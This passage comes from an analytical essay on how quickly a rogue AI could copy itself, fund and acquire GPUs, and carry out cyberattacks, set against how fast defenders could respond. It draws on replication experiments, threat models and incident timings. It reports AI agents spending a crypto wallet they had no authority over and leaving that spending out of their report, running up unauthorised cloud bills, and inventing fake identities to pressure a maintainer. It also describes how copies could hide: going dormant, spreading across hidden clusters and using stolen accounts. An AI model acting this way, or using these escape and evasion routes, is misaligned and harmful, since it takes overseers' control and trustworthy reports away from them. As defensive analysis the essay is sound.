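The targets were also easy. Each had one planted weakness of low difficulty, and none had the firewalls, intrusion detection or other defences of a real company. They stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to find one, and the target always had the right hardware. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less frightening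 result in a company with even moderate monitoring. The paper's list of limitations largely supports his view. A success rate of 33% on these targets is very little evidence of the success rate on defended ones. The time that a successful copy takes may differ less, since much of it is spent moving and installing large files.

Large files might also give the AI away. An expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model isn't like copying a small worm, and the article notes that hundreds of gigabytes moving around a monitored network would probably look suspicious. That is fair for most offices, but the machines that can run a copy tend to belong to organisations that work with AI, where people routinely move large models. Automatically blocking every large model transfer there would stop a lot of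 legitimate work. Air and colleagues also saw agents use several transfer methods, and in some runs an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of sending them from the first machine.

### What kind of machine a copy needs

The smaller Qwen models ran on a single data-centre GPU, the type of processor that runs large AI models, and the largest needed two. Few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for spreading outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that an AI can reach and break into.

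A frontier model needs far more memory than a small one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 63 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Such a model could copy itself only to another well-equipped data centre, whose owner would probably notice the unauthorised use of 63 GPUs.

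The smallest models can run on many more machines than larger ones can. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model, which was too big for any one TV box, across 15 boxes that cost about $55 each.

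It worked, but the 15 boxes together produced only 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word. At that rate, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens, which an agent can easily use up on one machine that is hard to break into. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on this kind of hardware to take days to double its number of copies. Each working copy of that model would also need 15 boxes, so a million hijacked boxes would run about 67,000 copies.

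In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only openly downloadable model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but couldn't carry out the whole sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

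Many people in the industry were unimpressed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects their objections, several of which start from limits Anthropic had stated itself. The emulated devices had an open connection that needed no login, so the result is an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run the model directing the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and involved no hacking, no agency and no self-replication. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) finds the threat less new than it seems.

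Kurtzer is right about the most important point, that nobody has shown a small model copying itself across real household devices and running on them alone. "A doubling time of days" is therefore an estimate for something that doesn't exist yet. He also complains that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread. This weakens the case that today's models would spread unprompted, but it matters less here because an estimate of how fast an AI could spread has to assume that it tries. The missing logins are a more serious problem, because getting past a login takes time and often fails.

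A third design avoids putting the full model on every machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm whose copies on weak machines send their queries to copies on machines with GPUs. The weak machines hold only the small agent program, and they let the worm reach parts of the network it otherwise couldn't. The worm can then spread to cameras and old office computers as long as it controls a few GPUs. The worm used an openly downloadable model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

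### Twenty doublings to a million

If one copy doubles every d hours, then after t hours there are

N = 2^(t ÷ d)

copies. Ten doublings make about a thousand copies and twenty make about a million, so the time to a million is twenty times the doubling time. The table works this out for the speeds above. The last row uses two days as an example of "days".

| Case | Doubling time | A thousand copies | A million copies |
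|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Palisade's pace, every attempt works | 54 minutes | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| Palisade's pace, one attempt in three works | 2.2 hours | 22.5 hours | 44 hours |
| Small models on household devices | 2 days | 20 days | 40 days |

The fourth row assumes that each copy makes one attempt every 54 minutes and that a third of attempts succeed, so the population grows by a third in each round instead of doubling. After n rounds there are (4/3)^n copies, so the population passes a million in the 49th round, at about 44 hours. Even though two in three attempts fail, the spread is only about two and a half times slower than if every attempt succeeded. To slow it much more, defenders have to make nearly all attempts fail. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, reaching a million copies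 would take about 52 days.

The time available for a response ranges from less than it takes to read an alert (first row) to more than a month (last row). A claim that AI would spread "at machine speed" could refer to any of the rows.

### What slows the doubling down

The table assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines and no defence, and growth at that rate can't last long even in the best case for the attacker. Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the ten days that a typical company took to detect an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant. Doubling every 54 minutes for ten days would produce more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the AI would run out of GPUs long before then.

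Slammer ran into such limits within minutes. If it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have gone from one infected machine to 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. It actually took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of its targets. After about three minutes, its own traffic had filled the available connections, so new copies competed with old ones for bandwidth. And as it spread, more of the addresses it guessed belonged to machines it had already infected. Growth of this kind follows an S-shaped curve, steep at first and flatter as targets run out.

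The best evidence on how the number of copies of a rogue AI would grow over time comes from Guan and colleagues, who ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, in a simulated company network of 33 machines. It spread to 20.4 machines on average. The number of copies rose in a roughly straight line, by about three machines a day on average, then levelled off as the harder targets remained. If the growth had been exponential, the same spread would correspond to a doubling time of about 38 hours.

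Part of the reason may be that 33 machines are too few for growth to become exponential. The copies also reserved targets so that no two attacked the same one, and with only a few easy machines left, a tenth copy could add little to what the first nine were doing. On the open internet, a worm would have more targets, but it would also have to search through far more useless ones. Every machine in the simulated network had at least one weakness that the worm could exploit, and none ran active defences. Guan and colleagues say they tested how well the worm reasons about a weak machine, not whether it can find rare weak machines among well-protected ones.

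The experiment may also have overstated the worm's speed. To save hardware, the researchers had all its copies use a shared pool of GPUs that was running from the start. A worm that had to wait for its first few GPUs would probably have spread more slowly. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up its own model on a new GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

However, the model was small and already old. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote rather than a bad choice of attack. Better models make fewer such mistakes. So 38 hours is neither a minimum nor a typical figure for future systems, but it suggests that in 2026 an AI worm on a poorly defended network needed days to do what would take hours under the doubling formula.

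### Why the first hours matter most

With exponential growth, half of all the copies appear in the last doubling. In the one-in-three case from the table, the AI has about 45 copies after 12 hours, about 2,000 after 24 hours and over four million after 48 hours, if there are enough machines. A security team that starts work at the 12-hour mark has to find 45 machines. A team that starts 12 hours later has to find more than forty times as many, spread across many more owners, networks and countries.

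An automatic response can therefore be worth a lot even when people are not very slow to respond. If software isolates the first infected machine within a minute, before a second copy exists, it prevents all further spread. If the alarm was false, a person can reconnect the machine in the morning. Isolating one machine on the second day removes only one copy out of thousands. But automation helps most at the very beginning, when there is the least evidence that anything is wrong, so early responses need to do little harm when they are mistaken.

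Delay does less harm if growth is closer to linear, as it was in the simulated company. Each day of waiting there added about three machines to clean, so it mattered much less whether a person or a program responded.

Defenders can start to shrink the population without removing every copy at once. They need to remove the average copy before it has made a replacement, which means within roughly one doubling time. That is a matter of seconds for Slammer, and about an hour at Palisade's pace if every attempt succeeds. A well-staffed security team might be able to respond within an hour on its own network during working hours, but most organisations could not do so at night. For a replicator that doubles every two days, people have about two days to find and clean each device, which is plenty of time if they are looking.

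### Slow copies can be hard to remove

Usually nobody monitors household devices for intrusions. The owner of a TV box has no security team and may notice only that the device has become sluggish. Zhou and Freeman describe their hypothetical replicator as slow but challenging to shut down, because it has no central point to switch off.

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, goes further in the Futurism article, where he expects that a rogue AI will soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. This is much more plausible for a small model than for a frontier model that needs dozens of GPUs per copy, since it is hard to imagine thousands of suitable and poorly guarded sites for the larger model at present.

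A replicator can spread again from the few devices that defenders fail to clean. Suppose it has reached a million devices and their owners clean 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 need ten doublings to get back to a million, which takes 20 days at two days per doubling if the cleaned devices are still vulnerable. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies can retake cleaned machines, and so that when one GPU machine is lost, its work moves to another.

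The traditional way to stop a worm for good is to fix the weakness that let it in, which works because an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. An AI-driven worm can look for another way in. Guan and colleagues' worm also exploited three security flaws that became public only after its model was trained, by reading the published descriptions. To stop such a worm, owners would have to fix most of the weaknesses on a device, and many have been slow to fix even one. In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems through a flaw whose fix had been available for months.

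A replicator might also avoid detection by going dormant. A small AI model that does nothing for a month is about as noticeable as any other large file on a disk. Slammer was noticed because it flooded the internet with traffic, but Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped after ten minutes and lain dormant on 75,000 machines. Defenders might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

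Manufacturers can help with this by sending out updates, internet providers by cutting off infected devices, and owners by replacing devices that nobody can update. That takes weeks of work by people in many organisations, so reacting within seconds doesn't help much. Automatic isolation only protects networks where somebody has installed it, and a $55 TV box is rarely on such a network.

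## How long would it take to gather money and computers?

A rogue AI can't rely on hijacked computers, because their owners may clean them, unplug them or throw them away. An AI seeking lasting power needs machines that nobody is trying to take back. That takes money, hardware, accounts in somebody's name, and people to do whatever can't be done over a network. The AI has to get most of these through outsiders who work at their own pace, so thinking faster doesn't help it much.

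### Waiting for other people

Freelance clients take days to review finished work, and the platform pays out on its own schedule. Banks and many cloud providers run "know your customer" checks, which require new customers to prove who they are. Anyone who buys hardware instead of renting it needs a person to receive the boxes, plug them in and pay for the electricity.

Cryptocurrency removes some of the waiting. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect self-funding AI systems to depend on it, because whoever holds the key to a crypto wallet controls the money and no bank has to approve the owner. Some cloud services and sellers of AI model access already accept cryptocurrency.

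An AI can also hire people or deceive them. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents pay humans to do physical jobs. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026, in which an agent under test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The agent still had to wait for the maintainer's decision.

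Identity checks are a weaker barrier than they look. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results for RepliBench, whose tasks include passing such checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. However, the tasks were simplified and left out obstacles such as a bank phoning back with questions.

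### METR's threat model

METR gave the first full account of this phase in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The account starts with an AI already outside human control, perhaps because somebody stole its weights. The AI then makes money, for example through business email compromise, a scam in which someone poses as a boss or supplier and tricks an employee into paying a false invoice. METR estimated that 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

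The AI would then spend the money on GPUs. It isn't a legal person, but METR thought that shell companies would get it past basic identity checks. It could also buy gaming GPUs at retail, which by METR's estimate made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models. The number of AI copies could grow into the thousands or millions. To avoid being shut down, they would spread across many small hidden clusters. METR concluded that authorities would struggle to find and shut down most of these clusters if the AI used known anonymity methods competently. METR found no decisive barrier to any of these steps.

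How many copies the AI could run depends heavily on GPU prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour in November 2026 for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. If each copy needs one H100, $200 million a year would run about 5,800 copies at that price, and a million copies would cost $34 billion a year. One GPU can serve several agents at once, so the AI could run more copies than this, but running millions would take either very cheap copies or far more money than 5% of one kind of fraud.

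Evidence since 2024 has made the earning step more plausible. Qu and colleagues cited a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic later reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index doesn't test whether an agent can find clients, stay on a platform after failed projects or earn more than it costs to run.

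To run a business, an AI would also have to stay on task for weeks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete weeks-long tasks. That year, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with that length doubling every 3.6 months. If the threshold is two working weeks (80 hours), that trend would reach it in under six months.

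Experiments by Air and colleagues showed that copying has also become easier. There is little evidence that hiding has, and most of what exists suggests otherwise. METR itself found in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies couldn't have concealed a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation. But police looking for hidden clusters wouldn't know which building to search, as an investigator at an AI company would.

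### How fast income turns into copies

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including failed attempts and transaction fees. Suppose each copy earns R dollars a month and costs C dollars a month to run. The AI rents computers in advance, gets paid at the end of a pay cycle of length D, and spends everything it has earned on more copies. The number of copies is then multiplied by R ÷ C in each cycle, and

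doubling time = D × ln 2 ÷ ln(R ÷ C).

Real figures for R are scarce. Qu and colleagues cite one agent whose owner said it published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $867 a month. They also cite the developer MiniMax's report that one of its models costs about $1 an hour to run, or $730 a month. The first two rows of the table use the $867 income. The last two use invented incomes of two and ten times the cost of an H100.

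| Running cost per month | Income per month | R ÷ C | Doubling time, paid monthly | Doubling time, paid weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $730 ($1 an hour) | $867 | 1.19 | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| $2,862 (one H100) | $867 | 0.30 | shrinks | shrinks |
| $2,862 (one H100) | $5,724 | 2 | 1 month | 1 week |
| $2,862 (one H100) | $28,620 | 10 | 9 days | 2 days |

In the first row, growing from one copy to a thousand takes over three years with monthly pay. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a thousand agents could each earn as much from blog posts as the first one did. In the last row, the same growth takes about three months, or three weeks with weekly pay.

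The pay cycle matters as much as the AI's skill. If a platform holds a new seller's earnings for a month instead of a week, the doubling time becomes about four times as long, whatever the AI does. The defender can therefore limit the AI's growth without detecting anything, as with a cap on a data centre's outbound traffic.

If providers shut down a fraction f of the copies in each cycle before those copies get paid, the multiplier falls to (1 − f) × R ÷ C. Shutting down 16% of the copies a month is enough to stop the blog-writing population from growing. If income were twice the cost, providers would have to shut down half the copies each cycle, and if it were ten times the cost, 90%. Shutting down individual copies is therefore nearly hopeless against a very profitable AI, and it makes more sense to target its income.

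### Money doesn't guarantee hardware

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources. That is true for web hosting, but it wasn't true for GPUs in early 2026, when many legitimate companies had the money to rent them and still couldn't get any.

*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. Half the providers the firm asked for a cluster of 64 H100-generation GPUs had nothing left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Large providers also preferred contracts of at least a year. A rogue AI with enough money to rent GPUs that spring might still have waited months, unless it could outbid another buyer or sublet from an existing customer.

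One copy of the largest frontier models needs roughly 64 GPUs, and at Sarı's price, renting 64 H100s costs about $180,000 a month. By November, Sarı could confirm that 30% of H100 listings were available, compared with 57% of listings for the RTX 4090, a gaming card that rents for $0.48 an hour. These percentages count catalogue entries, not machines, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that hardware for small models would be much easier to rent than hardware for large ones.

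### A scenario that takes months

The best-known timetable for this phase comes from a work of fiction, the *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*. It is one writer's variation on *AI 2027*, a widely read story about the arrival of superhuman AI, and it includes forecasts to support its numbers. In it, a company openly releases a capable model in mid-2026, and people set copies loose, often with some cryptocurrency to start them off. There are about 100,000 copies by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. About 70% of the November copies do nothing but earn money, much of it through crime.

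The wave begins in early July with many copies and reaches 100,000 by the start of November, so it doubles less often than the roughly once a week that growth from a single copy would require. From November to April, it doubles about every six weeks. In the comments under the scenario, one reader expected the AIs to put more early effort into building groups of human followers. Another commenter, apparently the author, agreed that some might, but said that copies of the story's stronger model are too large for the population ever to exceed a few million.

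November 2026 has passed without any public sign of 100,000 rogue AIs. This is evidence against the story's dates more than its mechanism, since models that could sustain such a wave may be arriving later. Even in this story, where the AIs start with money and governments are slow, gathering resources takes months.

### Stealing instead of buying

Someone who thinks months is far too long can point out that criminals buy stolen identities, hacked cloud accounts and ready-made scam kits from other criminals instead of opening bank accounts and waiting for invoices to be paid. A hacked cloud account has already passed its identity check, and its owner's card pays for whatever the thief rents.

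An AI can rent servers quickly once it has access to an account. In May 2026, an agent that was supposed to scan a hobbyists' network set up five large servers on its operator's Amazon account and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). The job needed a server costing $5 to $10 a month. Nobody had set a spending limit or required a person to approve purchases. An AI using a stolen account could have done the same on purpose.

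Agents have also taken very small amounts of money without permission. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app failed to get free test tokens, so it spent tokens from a wallet it had no authority to use (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens had little real value, and the model spent them only to finish its task.

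Larger thefts would provide a lump sum instead of the slow compounding shown in the table. A million dollars rents about 350 H100s for a month, if that many are available. Stealing the machines would avoid the dependence on rental supply, and Air and colleagues' agents needed about an hour per machine.

*What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares several fictional escape stories. In the fastest, an AI funds itself with a cryptocurrency scheme that easily gets past identity checks, takes over more than a billion devices through one software flaw, and wipes out humanity within a month. The comparison notes that such short timelines depend on strong assumptions about how quickly the AI improves and what it can do in the physical world. Most of the stories involve an AI far more capable than today's, which might also prepare in secret.

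For a merely competent AI, the objection seems right about the start of the phase but weaker about the rest. Such an AI could get some money and some GPUs within days, but keeping them is harder. The operator in the Amazon case was facing the bill after one day, and owners tend to try to recover stolen resources. If hacked accounts last three days on average, an AI running on 300 of them has to replace 100 a day, and each new break-in gives somebody another chance to notice. It can avoid this by using stolen money to rent machines openly, but then it faces the identity checks and the shortage again.

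### What investigators could see

Unlike a dormant copy on a TV box, an AI that buys things leaves records with other people, such as identity documents, invoices, payouts, and complaints from people it defrauded. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud provider becomes suspicious because several accounts are making large purchases in cryptocurrency and running programs that need enormous amounts of memory. The provider sells access to the model instead of telling the authorities. This is plausible, since it profits from its customers whoever they are.

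Records from outsiders are also better evidence than the AI's own account. According to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026), OpenAI's agent left the wallet spending out of its report.

None of these signs is specific to a rogue AI. Start-ups make sudden large orders, some honest customers pay in cryptocurrency, and companies increasingly let AI agents rent servers. Recognition is therefore poor on the four-part test. The engagement window is mostly weeks or months, which is long enough for people to investigate, and shrinks to days or hours only when the AI steals. The harm is partly reversible, because providers can close accounts and exchanges can sometimes freeze funds, though money that has moved through enough wallets is hard to recover. Whether a mistake is tolerable depends on the response.

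Suppose a provider flags large first orders, one flagged order in 10,000 comes from a rogue AI, and staff would catch nine in ten of those in time without an automatic response. Automation would then make the difference in one flagged order in 100,000. If holding an order for a day costs an honest customer $500, an automatic hold is worthwhile when missing a rogue AI would cost more than about $50 million. If automatically closing the account and deleting its data costs an honest customer $500,000, that threshold rises to about $50 billion. The provider could reasonably let software hold the order and have staff phone the customer before deleting anything.

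## How much time does an attack itself leave?

Suppose a rogue AI has the copies and computers it needs and begins to attack. The time people have to stop it depends on whether we count from the start of preparation or the start of execution. Preparation is everything an attacker does before the harm begins, such as breaking into a network, learning how the equipment works and putting tools in place. Execution is the part that does the harm. When people say an attack took seconds, they usually mean only the execution, and the preparation may have taken a year.

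The engagement window opens as soon as defenders can stop the threat, which may be long before execution begins. A ship's crew can't see a missile on its launcher, so for them the window opens when the missile appears on radar. Other forces may be able to act earlier, as the US military did in January 2024 when it destroyed several Houthi missiles on the ground in Yemen. Attackers who break into a computer network do much of their preparation inside the victim's systems, where the victim has at least some chance of noticing.

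Runaway agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but most of the evidence on how long serious attacks take comes from attacks that people carried out or directed. A rogue AI would face the same networks and machines.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout, and Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services.

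Two studies disagree about when the attack began. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, traces the likely first entry to phishing emails in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, date the start of the attack to March 2015 in their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). They conclude that the attackers had access for more than six months. The preparation therefore took at least six months and perhaps 19.

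| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | A phishing email with a disguised program reaches one of the three companies |
| March 2015 | Attackers send an infected Excel file to a grid company in western Ukraine |
| 23 December 2015, about 3:30 pm | Attackers open breakers (switches that cut off the current) at two companies |
| About 4 pm | Attackers open breakers at the third company |
| That evening | Engineers restore power, within three hours at one company and six hours overall |
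| Late February 2016 | The companies still can't operate the breakers remotely |

Before that afternoon, the attackers had emailed Word and Excel files to office staff, and anyone who enabled the files' built-in scripts installed a program that let the attackers in. They stole passwords and used them to get from the office network into the network that controls the grid. They had to learn three control systems, because each of the three companies used a different one. They also wrote malicious software for the small converters that pass commands on to the substations, and SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand. The two organisations think the attackers' greatest strength was this long reconnaissance rather than any tool.

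The attack itself was fast and visible. At one company, operators watched the cursors on their screens move and open the breakers. The attackers disabled the converters so that nobody could close the breakers remotely, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They had also scheduled some backup power supplies to switch off. Engineers restored power by going to the substations and working the equipment by hand.

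Anyone who started to investigate at 3:30 pm was too late to help the first two companies. The third had about half an hour, and a phone call from one of the first two might have saved it, but both were presumably still working out what was happening to them. There was far more time during the preparation, when weekly checks of the remote logins would have given at least 26 chances to spot the intruders.

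The companies also had chances to notice the attack being prepared. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 signs that the attackers' preparation would have produced, and rates 34 as relatively likely to be noticed. Sixteen of 52 antivirus products recognised the program in the May 2014 email. These counts benefit from hindsight, since an odd email looks much more significant after a blackout. But the companies don't seem to have continuously monitored their control networks, so the attackers did not have to be fast or especially stealthy.

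Some of the remedies that SANS and E-ISAC suggest, like a cap on outbound traffic, don't need anyone to react. A company can limit each workstation to the breakers in one area, so an intruder who takes over one screen can't black out the whole region. It can also make remote connections expire after a set time. An automatic lock on the breakers would be riskier, because operators sometimes cut off many customers on purpose to prevent a wider blackout, and a lock that triggered at that moment could cause one.

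### Break-ins that take minutes

The security industry has measured the speed of intruders mainly by breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine in a network to a second. CrowdStrike (2026), the security firm that introduced the measure, reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the earlier averages as 1 hour 58 minutes in the firm's 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report.

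Breaking out does no harm by itself, but harm can follow quickly. In one intrusion, data started leaving the network within four minutes of first access, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). In the fastest cases investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of another security firm, attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes.

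CrowdStrike used to tell defenders to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in 60. The hour for fixing alone is now twice the average breakout time. In September 2026 its president said there was "no gap left to measure", and the firm is dropping breakout time as a metric. Columbus found its executives still debating what should replace it. CrowdStrike sells fast automated defences, so it has a commercial reason to stress speed. *Nowhere, man* (2026), from its competitor Sophos, concluded that despite the hype, AI hadn't fundamentally changed practical defence.

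Several organisations have now timed AI agents that ran most or all of an intrusion. In July 2026, an agent attacked one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract attackers, and completed the whole attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The agent could respond to what it saw in under half a second, so the attack took at least 1,500 times as long as a single response. Even so, few security teams could have investigated and stepped in within 13 minutes. A real company's systems might have slowed the agent more than the decoy did.

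Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told Columbus that people at keyboards issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. At 50 commands an hour, a person would need 30 hours to issue as many commands as an agent does in one. Meyers also said that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 AI-run intrusions in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Microsoft's annual security report found that AI had shortened password hunting, movement between machines and data theft from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*).

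An automatic defence that blocks only one route may delay an attack very little, as one of CrowdStrike's cases shows. In a campaign against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, firewalls or access controls blocked an agent's first attempt on one network. The agent switched to another method 29 seconds later, and after a further 17 minutes it had stolen five scrambled passwords from the server that manages logins. Disconnecting the infected machine would have given the defenders much more time than the half-minute they gained by blocking one route.

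The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that reports security flaws to the people who can fix them, has published a full set of timings for an attack on its own systems. Attackers got into its ticketing system on 21 September 2026 through two previously unknown flaws, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an agent had full control of the server within seconds, then stole data and moved into other services. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to respond and needed another nine hours to contain it.

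Detection therefore took up only about 1% of a response loop that lasted more than 28 hours. Most of the delay came from planning and from getting the volunteers together in person. A company with paid staff on call at night should do much better, but it would have to be over a hundred times faster to finish within the 13 minutes the Amazon attack took.

### Faster preparation

The Ukrainian companies had months of warning signs because their attackers needed months, but AI agents may need less time. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case from Unit 42 in which an attacker with AI agents did weeks' worth of intrusion work in under ten hours. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Chinese-linked groups were exploiting critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration.

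Cathedral, a security start-up, set AI agents on the AI developer Anthropic under a programme that pays researchers for finding weaknesses. The agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, October 2026). They got in through flaws in business software made by other companies. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights.

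The 12-hour figure excludes some of the work. According to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. So even with AI agents, the attempt took days in total, and the researchers got in through software that Anthropic had not written. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

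Anthropic's response was also fairly quick. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. That was too late to keep the salary records private, but it would probably have been soon enough to stop an intruder who still had to find a route from there to the weights and copy a terabyte through a limited connection.

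Faster preparation by intruders hurts defenders badly if the chance of detection is the same every day, as in the calculation for slow transfers of weights. If that chance is 1%, intruders have a 0.3% chance of going unnoticed for 575 days, but a 99.6% chance of going unnoticed for ten hours.

But the chance of noticing intruders may depend more on what they do than on how long they stay. An agent that issues 1,500 commands in an hour leaves as many traces as a person who issues them over a week, and monitoring software can check every one. In that case, faster preparation doesn't make the intruder harder to detect, but it does leave defenders less time to respond. A Ukrainian engineer who found the intruders halfway through would have had at least three months to remove them. Someone who finds an agent halfway through a ten-hour intrusion has five hours, which may well fall at night.

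Attacks on physical equipment probably won't speed up as much as attacks on office networks. An AI can read the manuals for three control systems in minutes, and equipment makers had posted a surprising amount about the Ukrainian grid online. But the AI would still have to test its malicious software on real converters or accept a higher risk of failure. Nobody has measured how long this would take an AI, but weeks seems a more reasonable guess than months or minutes.

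### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine and soon reached companies around the world. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a major transport hub in 16 seconds.

NotPetya combined two tools (Columbia SIPA, 2022). EternalBlue, which hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz collected passwords from an infected machine's memory. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw months earlier, but NotPetya could still infect a patched machine if it found that machine's password in the memory of an unpatched one. This helps explain why it spread so quickly inside a single organisation, where many computers accept the same administrators'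 passwords.

Preparation took much longer. In the spring of 2017, the attackers took over the update servers of a small Ukrainian firm that made accounting software used by businesses across the country. This gave them a hidden way into thousands of computers, and they waited until June to use it.

The shipping company Maersk, which at the time carried nearly a fifth of the world's container capacity, had this accounting software on a single computer in its Odessa office, which was enough for NotPetya to infect its network. Its IT staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, about 160 times as long as the bank's network had lasted. Rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs took ten days and depended on luck, because the staff could find only one surviving copy of the data that controls who may log in to what. That copy was on a server in Ghana that a power cut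 had knocked offline before NotPetya arrived, protecting it as an automatic disconnection would have.

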